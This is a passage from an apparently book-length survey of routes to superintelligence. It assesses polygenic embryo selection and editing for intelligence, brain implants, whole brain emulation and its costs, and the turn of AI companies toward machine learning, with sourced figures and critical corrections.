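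### The best of several embryos

Full siblings differ genetically because each inherits a random half of each parent's genes. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 and therefore a variance of 225. If the genetic differences that parents pass on account for half of this, they contribute 112.5. About half of that amount, 56.25, appears between siblings, and its square root is 7.5. Embryos from one couple would therefore have a spread (standard deviation) of about 7.5 IQ points. The average gain from choosing the best one is:

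gain = expected best of *n* draws × spread among the embryos

The first factor comes from the bell curve. On average, the best of 2 random draws is 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 is 1.54 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above. With a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the gains are about 4, 11.5 and 24 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, notes that the gap between the highest and lowest of ten siblings could be 23 points, twice the gain from choosing the highest instead of a random one.

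Extra embryos soon add little, and a couple choosing from 1,000 would gain less than six times as much as a couple choosing from two. The figures assume a genetic score that captures every inherited difference that matters.

### What real scores can detect

Researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and weight each genetic variant by how strongly it is associated with higher results. A person's polygenic score is the sum of the weights for their variants, and real scores are far from perfect.

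In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues used genetic scores that explained about 5% of the variation in intelligence. They had the genomes and test results of 919 young Greek men, and simulated the children of 500 random pairings among them. Choosing the top-scoring embryo added about 3 IQ points when there were ten embryos and about 2.5 when there were five, the typical number from an IVF cycle.

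Polygenic scores have improved since then. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (Lin and Plomin, 2025) reports that they explained 12% of the variation among young British adults. But those adults came from different families, and a couple needs to know how their own embryos differ. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that about half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational outcomes comes from differences between families.

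A score can pick up such differences without measuring anything in the child's own biology. Suppose parents with certain variants tend to read more to their children. The children inherit many of the same variants, so the variants will predict high test results even if reading causes the advantage. Two siblings grow up in the same home, so this part of the prediction doesn't help show which of them will do better. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review, found that the loss of accuracy within families is much smaller for disease than for cognitive and behavioural traits.

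For an imperfect score, the spread in the formula becomes 15 × 0.71 × *r*. The factor of 0.71 is included because scores vary less among siblings than in the population, and *r* is the difference in siblings' IQs, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation difference in their scores. The table gives the average gain in IQ points.

| Score | *r* | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 |
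|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, as in 2014 | 0.71 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 24.3 |
| Herasight's claim | 0.45 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 | 15.5 |
| 12% of variation, nothing lost within families | 0.35 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 11.9 |
| 12% of variation, *r* halved within families | 0.17 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 6.0 |

The bottom row is most relevant to a couple using an academic score. If "half of the prediction" means half of the variation explained rather than half of *r*, the gain from five embryos is about 3 points instead of 2.

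Herasight, an American company that sells embryo scores, reports a much better result, a correlation (*r*) of 0.45 after correcting for errors in the short tests used to check the score. Without the correction, *r* is about 0.36 and the gain from choosing among five embryos is about 4.4 points. The correction is legitimate, because an embryo's genes affect ability rather than a test result, but outsiders can't reproduce the result because the company keeps its scoring method secret.

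Critics and supporters also disagree about how good any score could become. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, puts the upper limit at about 6 points from ten embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a more sympathetic cost-benefit analysis, puts it at 9 for scores based on common variants. By the formula above, these limits correspond to heritabilities of about 0.14 and 0.3, so the dispute is about how much of the measured heritability remains when researchers compare siblings.

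The embryo with the best score may also fail to become a baby. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that using the best score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos could add about 3 IQ points. Its estimates fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points for two groups of patients once it accounted for the number of eggs, chromosomal faults, failed implantation and miscarriage. Couples who reject embryos for other reasons, such as disease risk, will gain even less.

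The average gain is also not guaranteed for any one child. Karavani and colleagues considered parents of average IQ who choose among ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and there is about a one in four chance that the child will be below average. They could check such predictions in adults only for height. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that the child with the top score was the tallest in only a quarter of the large families they studied.

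### What companies sell

By February 2026, Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus were offering polygenic embryo selection, according to Live Science (2026). Not all of them score intelligence, but CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that Nucleus does, along with height, eye colour and about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports an advertised difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the best and the worst, the gain over a random embryo is about 7 points, and the score would have to be nearly as accurate as Herasight claims its own is. If it is the gap between the best and the average, it exceeds the 11.5 points that Shulman and Bostrom calculated for a perfectly accurate score.

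Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional bodies have called the promise of smarter and healthier children premature and reckless, though scientists are divided. A 2026 review, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, notes that fertility clinics do not offer this screening as standard care.

Independent tests on embryos are scarce. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (2026) tested scores for breast cancer rather than intelligence. Choosing an embryo by genetic score instead of appearance typically changed the chosen embryo's ranking by only 10 to 12 points. The researchers did not recommend the method on its own for routine care.

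American law largely lets companies and clinics decide which traits to screen embryos for. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* describes how Genomic Prediction at first offered intelligence screening only for a predicted IQ below 75. Its co-founder Stephen Hsu expected the public to demand selection for high intelligence, and thought another company would offer it if his did not. British clinics may test embryos only for conditions that the fertility regulator has approved, which excludes high intelligence. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that some British patients had got round this rule by asking for their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight.

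### Several generations in a dish

Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger changes from iterated embryo selection, in which the chosen embryos are used to breed new ones and only the last generation grows up. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with describing its modern form in 2009.

In each round, the laboratory would take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm. Shulman and Bostrom allowed six months or less for this step. With a perfect score and ten embryos per family, five rounds would add a total of 58 points in about two and a half years. A score with an *r* of 0.17 would add 14. Both totals assume that genetic variation and the score's accuracy stay the same from round to round.

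The scores would probably become less accurate over repeated rounds, because most use markers that lie near the variants that affect the trait, and each mixing of the parents' DNA separates some markers from those variants. Cattle breeders deal with this by measuring new animals and recalculating the weights. A laboratory breeding embryos would have no adults to test, so the score could keep rising over ten rounds while each round added less intelligence. The laboratory would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, which would leave the children less closely related to the couple who raised them.

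The missing step is making the eggs and sperm. Researchers have produced live mice from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, but by the end of 2025 no one had reported a working human egg or sperm grown entirely this way. Katsuhiko Hayashi, who led much of the mouse work, estimated in 2025 that human ones were about seven years away. In September 2025 a team in Oregon tried a shortcut, placing the nucleus of a skin cell in a donated egg and inducing it to discard half its chromosomes. Only about 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and their chromosomes were abnormal.

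*In vitro eugenics* (Sparrow, 2013) pointed out that laboratories could use such repeated breeding to study hereditary disease as well as to make children. Researchers therefore have a reason to develop the missing step even if nobody wants more intelligent children.

### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

Hsu, a physicist by training, made the largest claim for genetics. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he argued that genetic variants already present in the human population could produce someone as far beyond John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person.

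Hsu's calculation assumes that 10,000 variants affect intelligence, that each has the same small effect and that the effects add up. The standard deviation in the number of favourable variants a person has is then about √10,000, or 100. Von Neumann, at perhaps six standard deviations above the mean, would have had about 600 more favourable variants than the average person. Someone with all 10,000 would be about 100 standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to 1,500 IQ points.

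Hsu acknowledged that the figure of 100 standard deviations does not account for how common each variant is. In a fuller example in the same notes, an average person carries 9,000 favourable variants and 1,000 unfavourable ones, while someone three standard deviations above average carries 900 unfavourable ones. One standard deviation is therefore about 33 variants, and removing all 1,000 unfavourable ones gives a gain of about 30 standard deviations, not 100. That would still be 450 IQ points, though it is doubtful that IQ points mean anything so far above average. The estimate of 10,000 variants is also rough, because the signal Hsu was looking for was smaller than the noise in the data.

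Hsu's best evidence comes from farming. After more than 100 generations of selection, maize bred for high oil content differs from maize bred for low oil content by 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild hens lay about one egg a month and farmed hens almost one a day.

These results only weakly support the idea of a jump of 30 standard deviations in people. Hsu's argument that genetic effects add up depends on unfavourable variants being rare, so that few people carry two that interact. A simple sum therefore works fairly well for ordinary people. But a genome with none of the 1,000 unfavourable variants would differ from everyone's at hundreds of places, and nobody has data on how such a brain would develop. Maize breeders also measured the oil in each generation and could see when something went wrong. Even so, farmed hens often break bones, partly because their eggshells take so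 much calcium. Selection for extreme intelligence might damage health or sanity in ways that a score based on ordinary people could not predict. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* lists the "unclear effects of going many SDs up" among the drawbacks of repeated selection.

Hsu's forecast about the scores has also proved too optimistic. He expected genomes to predict cognitive ability within ten years, once researchers had data on roughly a million people. Eleven years later, Lin and Plomin's scores explained 12% of the variation in ability, far less than the more than half that Hsu attributed to genes.

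Even a person much more intelligent than von Neumann might not be a superintelligence. In the *SRG 4* discussion, one participant adapted Good's argument to an "ultraintelligent person" who could produce even better people. Another replied that someone three standard deviations above von Neumann could master any one field but would lack the time and memory to master them all. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all fields, so a team of such people specializing in different fields would come closer to meeting it than any one member.

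### Editing embryos

Editing an embryo's DNA would avoid the need to find a lucky combination of genes among sibling embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

He was trying to disable a single gene. Raising intelligence would be far harder. Hsu estimated that it takes about 40 variants to make a difference of one standard deviation, so an editor would need roughly 40 correct changes to add 15 IQ points. If each change had a 1% chance of causing serious damage, an embryo with 40 changes would have a one in three chance of being harmed. The editor would also have to know which variants cause the difference, while a polygenic score can use markers that lie near them. In 2020 Michael Zuccaro and colleagues found that cutting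 one gene in human embryos often caused them to lose part or all of a chromosome. Newer editing tools reduce this risk by changing single letters without cutting through both strands of the DNA, but an editor would still have to know which letters to change.

By late 2025 three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, had announced work on embryo editing. Preventive, which had raised about $30 million, and Manhattan Genomics both said they aimed to prevent disease. Bootstrap Bio had also shown interest in enhancement.

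The law is much stricter on embryo editing than on embryo selection. Since 2015 the US Congress has used its spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Britain prohibits clinics from implanting one. In May 2025 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, finds the effects of embryo editing on the species unclear, but observes that some families are already buying a potential genetic advantage that others can't.

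### What implants transmit

Engineers measure the speed of brain implants in bits per second, counting each choice of a target in bits, as Ashby did. In a 2017 trial by Chethan Pandarinath and colleagues, the best of three paralysed participants sent 3.7 bits a second by controlling a cursor. Musk's company Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had reached 8 bits a second.

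Other teams decode attempted speech. Francis Willett and colleagues reached 62 words a minute in 2023 with a woman who could no longer speak clearly, though the computer got about one word in four wrong. Nicholas Card and colleagues reported 97.5% accuracy in 2024, at about 32 words a minute. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so 62 words a minute is about 6 bits a second before allowing for errors.

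These rates are life-changing for someone who is paralysed. But they only approach the roughly 10 bits a second at which healthy people already type, speak and move, so a healthy person would gain almost nothing from them. Neuralink's implant has only 1,024 electrodes.

More electrodes would not necessarily speed up communication. In 2025 the company Paradromics reported more than 200 bits a second from sheep, but that rate measured how well the implant revealed which sounds the animals were hearing. A person might receive that much information without being able to send deliberate messages any faster.

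Implants that write to the brain have come closer to improving a mental ability. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They recorded the activity of memory cells while the patients remembered images correctly, then stimulated the same region with each patient's own pattern. Short-term memory improved by about 35%. Epilepsy often damages memory, so the gain may not carry over to healthy people, and the study tested only one kind of memory, not reasoning.

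No brain implant has been shown to raise general ability in a healthy person, and hardly any healthy people have had one. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes in his brain. He wanted to record its activity to study speech, not to raise his own abilities. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and surgeons removed most of the equipment within months.

Erler and Müller also discuss headsets that read brain activity from outside the skull. Some Chinese schools have tried a headband intended to monitor pupils' attention, but critics question how reliably it measures anything. Even if the headband didn't work, it might make pupils concentrate because they would know somebody was watching.

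### How long one round takes

The table compares the time for one round of improvement, including the wait to see whether it worked.

| Method | Time for one round | Cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among embryos | About 20 years | The child has to grow up |
| Editing embryos | About 20 years | The child has to grow up |
| Repeated selection | About 6 months, then 20 years after the last round | Growing eggs and sperm; nobody can test ability until the end |
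| New implant | Several years | Design, approval, surgery and follow-up |
| New software for an implant | Minutes to days | The user has to try it |

Researchers can improve a genetic score much faster than they can test it in selected children, because they can check it on people who are already adults. In this way they raised the share of variation explained from about 5% to 12% within a decade. The first baby from polygenic embryo selection was born in 2020, and Lin and Plomin found that their scores predicted almost nothing in infancy and became substantially accurate only by early adulthood. A useful comparison of selected children with their predictions is therefore unlikely before about 2040.

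Repeated selection could fit 56 rounds into a 28-year human generation, but there would be no adults to test. Implant software has the quickest cycle, but it improves how the computer reads the brain without changing the brain.

If parents chose the best of five embryos in every generation, each generation would gain 5.6 points at the accuracy Herasight claims. That is less than the 7.5 points in the earlier example of breeding from parents 15 points above average. A rise of 100 points would take 18 generations, or about 500 years. With the academic score in the bottom row of the table of gains, it would take about 1,300 years.

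## Emulating a whole brain, 2008–2026

No one can tell whether embryo selection worked until the child grows up. Whole brain emulation would avoid that wait by copying an adult brain, including what it has learned. Moravec imagined a surgeon replacing a living patient's brain layer by layer, but most current plans start with a dead brain and destroy it. They follow the steps Bostrom described in 2014, from preserving and slicing the brain to running a model of it.

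The slices are a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the microscopes have to show nerve fibres only about 50 nanometres across. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks its synapses, and people correct the mistakes. The result is a connectome, a complete map of the neurons and their connections. The finished model also needs a simulated body in a simulated world.

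Preservation is the most advanced of these steps. In 1971 George Martin could only assume that frozen brains would keep their information. In 2015 Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published a method that prevents damage from ice. They pump glutaraldehyde into the brain, which binds proteins together and holds the cells' structure in place. Then they add antifreeze and cool the brain to about −135°C, turning it into a glassy solid. The Brain Preservation Foundation gave prizes for preserving a rabbit's brain in 2016 and a pig's in 2018, after electron microscope images showed that the synapses had kept their structure.

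Glutaraldehyde is lethal, so nobody expects to revive a brain treated this way, and an emulation would be the patient's main hope. The images show that the structures that probably hold memories survive, but they can't show that the memories do.

### The 2008 roadmap

After a 2007 workshop of neuroscientists and computer experts in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out in *Whole Brain Emulation* what the later steps would require. Like Hanson, they argued that people could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks.

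Whole brain emulation is feasible only if the copy can leave out everything below some level of detail. A program that imitates an old computer tracks that computer's bits and ignores the electric currents that carry them, because small changes in current don't affect the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Turbulent water lacks it, since tiny eddies affect large ones, and brains may lack it too.

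The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. The table gives the requirements for a human brain running at normal speed, and the years in which Sandberg and Bostrom expected computers to provide the necessary operations. The earlier date follows the trend in supercomputers and the later one the trend in ordinary computers.

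| Level | What the model tracks | Operations a second | Memory in terabytes | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's spikes and connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 2044–2087 |
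| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 2052–2100 |
| 10 | Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111–2201 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

They labelled all the dates as the years when $1 million would buy the necessary computer, but the supercomputer dates start from Roadrunner, which they priced at about $100 million. For level 4, they assumed 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ operations a second, not the 10¹⁸ they gave.

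With those corrections, the hardware forecast has done fairly well. Supercomputers first passed 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2022, three years later than forecast. Ordinary computers did much better, thanks to graphics chips. By the roadmap's trend, $1 million would have bought about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2022, but it actually bought 625 graphics cards with a combined speed of about 5 × 10¹⁶.

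Memory fell further behind the roadmap's forecast, which was that $1 million would buy 8,000 terabytes of working memory by 2019. At the actual price of roughly $4 a gigabyte, that much would have cost about $32 million.

The forecast was least accurate about emulating brains. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate, and thought computing power and money for scanning were the most likely limits on larger projects. As of 2026, nobody has a complete emulation of a worm, although a cheap computer could easily run one.

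### Maps and recordings

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews developments since the roadmap. It keeps the roadmap's distinction between a simulation, which produces the same outputs as the original, and an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

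Mapping neural connections has become much cheaper. The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, took 15 years and cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron, largely because microscopes are faster and software does most of the tracing.

At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The real figure would be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and branch more. Max Schons, who led the 2025 review, estimates that correcting the software's mistakes costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron (Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*). The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

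A connectome also leaves out how each neuron behaves and how strongly it affects others, which is why the worm's map alone was not enough. Researchers can measure these properties only in a living brain, and they have never recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and about half of the worm's neurons. Most recordings use a protein that glows when a neuron is active but usually responds too slowly to show single spikes. Each session lasts only minutes or hours.

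Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. The wiring also varies between worms, and 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ even when the worms are the same age and sex.

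BAAIWorm, a model published in 2024, includes 136 of the worm's roughly 300 neurons. It has a simulated body with 96 muscles and moves towards attractive chemicals with a realistic zigzag. But the researchers could check only five of the neurons against direct electrical recordings. They chose many of the synapses' properties by searching for values that reproduced the activity seen in real worms. Several sets of values might reproduce that activity equally well but could produce different behaviour in situations the recordings didn't cover.

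Another group, led by Quilee Simeon, trained neural networks to predict the worm's brain activity from recordings of 284 animals, without using the wiring. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from 8,400 worms, based on how quickly the error fell as data was added.

In mammals the shortage of recordings will be much worse. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in a mouse, or roughly 1% of its brain, and light doesn't penetrate far enough into tissue to show the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then applying those rules to maps of larger brains. This is sensible because microscopists can take as long as they like over dead tissue. But nobody has yet shown that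 a neuron's behaviour can be reliably predicted from its structure, and the prospects for human emulation depend heavily on whether it can.

### The simulated fruit fly

The most impressive results so far have come from work on the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Stuart Berg and colleagues followed in 2025 with the connectome of a male's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons. Their map includes the nerve cord, which is the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord and controls its legs and wings.

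Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female's map into a working model in 2024. Each model neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards a resting level. When a neuron fires, it raises the voltage of the neurons it connects to if it is excitatory, and lowers it if it is inhibitory. The size of the change depends on how many synapses join the two cells. A neuron whose voltage reaches a threshold fires and then resets.

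The map supplied the connections and the number of synapses. Software predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and the modellers inferred from that whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. They left out the differences in shape and chemistry that make real neurons respond differently to the same input.

Even this crude model predicted some behaviour correctly. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the wiring to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. They tested the model's predictions about feeding and grooming against real flies, and the two agreed well. This is strong evidence that the wiring alone determines a good deal of simple behaviour. But as Schons points out, most of the model brain was inactive during the tests, whereas a living brain is always active.

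Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, which reproduces a later launch announcement, credits this model with predicting motor behaviour "at 95% accuracy". The model had no body, and its published tests mainly covered feeding and grooming, so a high score means that most predictions about those circuits were correct, not that the model does 95% of what a fly does. The tests did not cover flying, courtship or learning.

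The announcement came from Eon Systems, whose team includes Shiu. In March 2026 the company released a video of the model controlling a virtual body. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the company's claim that this was a complete brain emulation producing several behaviours.

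Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more cautious. The engineers connected Shiu's brain model to an existing model of the fly's visual system and an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program activates the sensory neurons that match any virtual sugar or dust the fly is touching and calculates the brain's response. It then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them steer, another sets walking speed, and others start feeding or grooming.

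The engineers chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The company compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without modelling the engine. It also calls the visual system "somewhat decorative", because what the fly sees hardly affects what it does.

By the definition above, the video mixes emulation with simulation. The fly's decision to eat passes through a copy of real wiring. Its walk looks natural because the leg controllers learned to imitate walking, and it would look as natural with a much worse model of the brain. Kenneth Hayworth, a fly neuroscientist who took part in the 2007 workshop and has long promoted brain preservation, called the video misleading. He thinks a true upload of a fly is years to decades away.

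The model also cannot learn, because its synapses never change strength. When a real fly smells an odour and then gets a shock, some of its synapses change strength, so the same odour later produces a different response. In the model, an odour and a shock would set off a burst of activity, but once it died away, every voltage would return to its resting level and the model would be exactly as it was before. It could hold information only while activity kept circulating.

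Adding this ability is difficult because researchers would need to know the rules by which each type of synapse changes. They can photograph a synapse in full detail only once, after the animal is dead, so they can't watch the same one change over days.

### Scanning a human brain

Estimates for the mouse brain are the best guide to the cost of scanning a human brain. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Correcting the tracing of its neurons would cost another $7–21 billion.

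A human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse's. Imaging it at the same speed as a mouse brain would take 270,000 microscope-years, or 27,000 electron microscopes running for ten years. Imaging alone would cost $540–810 billion. The images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The best compression reported so far would reduce this to around 20 exabytes, which would fill 20 million one-terabyte drives.

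Schons found the whole idea absurd when he first read the Wellcome figures, and has since changed his mind. He gives three reasons:

- Expansion microscopy soaks tissue in a gel that swells to as much as twenty times its original size, so cheaper light microscopes can show the synapses. Fluorescent dyes can also mark particular molecules, which electron microscopes mostly miss.
- E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which show up as a distinct colour. Software can then recognise two distant fragments as parts of the same cell.
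- Google's PATHFINDER software judges whether a traced neuron has a plausible shape, and reduces human correction about 80-fold.

Schons thinks these advances could bring the cost of mapping a mouse brain down to about $100 million over five years. His figures aren't based on a finished mouse map, and the light microscopes still have to become much faster. In 2025 Mojtaba Tavakoli and colleagues used expansion to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that speed a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years, longer than with the electron microscopes.

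Faster light microscopes exist, but they don't yet show enough detail to trace every neuron. If engineers could build one that was sharp enough and fifty times as fast, about 18,000 of them could scan a human brain in a year. At $250,000 each, they would cost $4.5 billion, which a large government or company could afford.

Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. He multiplies the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000, roughly the ratio of human to mouse neurons. Imaging time depends on brain volume, so the ratio of volumes, 2,700, would be a better multiplier for imaging.

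With about $100 million, Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years. A convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human figure is lower than his estimate for the first human connectome alone, so it depends on prices continuing to fall. He admits that the costs could easily be ten times as high and that the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. Hayworth expects human uploading to take many decades and perhaps centuries.

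The field's small size is a good reason for optimism. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so progress has been slow partly because so few people have tried. Money would help most with scanning, since a well-funded project can buy more microscopes. It would help less with working out the rules of learning, because nobody yet knows how many measurements that requires.

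AI could also shorten the schedule, as it already has for tracing. Schons doubts that it will speed up everything else as much, because technicians still have to fix, cut, stain and photograph tissue, and the chemistry limits how fast they can work. He is probably right about the scan itself, but AI could still save years by choosing better experiments and finding models that need less data.

### Running a human brain

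In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, though the scan was far too coarse to show a single cell. They gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The chips spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another.

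Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest model neurons would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations a second. This agrees with the roadmap's level 4 once the multiplication is corrected. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding the model would take 12,500 to 37,500 of them. Schons's own figure is 20,000. Newer chips with 288 gigabytes would reduce the range to 3,500 to 10,400.

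Speed is a harder requirement to meet. For 20,000 chips to reach 10¹⁹ operations a second, each would have to perform 5 × 10¹⁴. An H100 can do that on the large, regular multiplications that AI uses, but it performs only about 7 × 10¹³ on ordinary arithmetic, so an emulation that relied on ordinary arithmetic would need about 150,000 of them.

Programmers can avoid most of this work. The average neuron probably fires about once a second, so if a program updates every synapse thousands of times a second, nearly all of those updates happen when no signal has arrived. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, memory again determines the number of chips. Simulating learning would increase that number, because the program would need to store a record of each synapse's recent activity.

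These estimates also assume that simple models of neurons are enough. If an emulation needs level 5, reaching Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10²² operations a second would require 20 million chips, even if the chips ran as fast as they do on AI work.

At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the 20,000-chip version would cost $40,000 an hour. Hanson's uploaded lawyers could undercut living ones because the computer running each one rented for $4 an hour. If the price of computing fell a thousandfold every twenty years, as Moravec reported it had in the past, the hourly cost would take about 27 years to fall from $40,000 to $4.

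The first emulations would also be unlikely to think much faster than people. A detailed model might advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. To run at Moravec's thousandfold speed, the computer would have to finish each step in a ten-millionth of a second. A signal in optical fibre travels 20 metres in that time, which is less than the width of a hall with 20,000 chips. Chips at opposite ends of the hall could exchange messages less often than every step, because nerve signals between distant parts of a brain take milliseconds, but a thousandfold speed-up would still need very different hardware.

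Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, in which case they would not be uploads of anyone. Such an emulation would lack any one person's education and memories, which lie in the connections of that person's brain. It would have to learn as a child does, so its makers would have to include synapses that change. Raising it to the age of 20 at normal speed would cost about $7 billion at $40,000 an hour. After that, its owners could run as many copies as they had chips for.

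## Machine learning becomes the main route, 2012–2026

Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and they have not yet finished emulating a worm. Some of the largest companies in the world work on machine learning, in which a program acquires its abilities from examples and practice. Several of them now say they intend to build a superintelligence.

### A philosopher's subject becomes a product

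People who had studied the idea took it into business. Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, and two years later he co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In 2023 three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published recommendations for governing superintelligence, which they thought might arrive within ten years. Sutskever left in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, which said its only product would be a safe superintelligence. By February 2025 investors valued the company at $30 billion, though it had no product to sell. Meta set up Superintelligence Labs the same year.

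In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) replied to him. Altman was premature in Vinge's sense of the word, which requires minds above the human level, and forecasters were still arguing about when those would come.

### How the method works

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, which Sutskever built with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, won an image-recognition contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Huxiu's *人工智能八十年进化史* (2026), a Chinese history of AI, attributes the improvement to training methods, a large collection of labelled photographs, and graphics chips all becoming good enough at the same time.

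A neural network contains a great many numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly its units affect one another. To train a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, engineers follow roughly these steps:

1. They fill the network with random weights and give it a passage of text.
2. The network assigns a probability to every word that might come next.
3. A program calculates the error, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. If *p* was a quarter, the error is 2 bits. If *p* was a half, it is 1 bit.
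4. The program works out, for every weight at once, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error, and changes each one slightly.
5. The program repeats this over trillions of words.

The network learns grammar and history without being taught them directly, because they help with prediction. Similarly, a network that can add can more easily predict the last line of a worked sum.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. This closely resembles Ashby's plan for an intelligence amplifier, which failed because a blind search takes too long.

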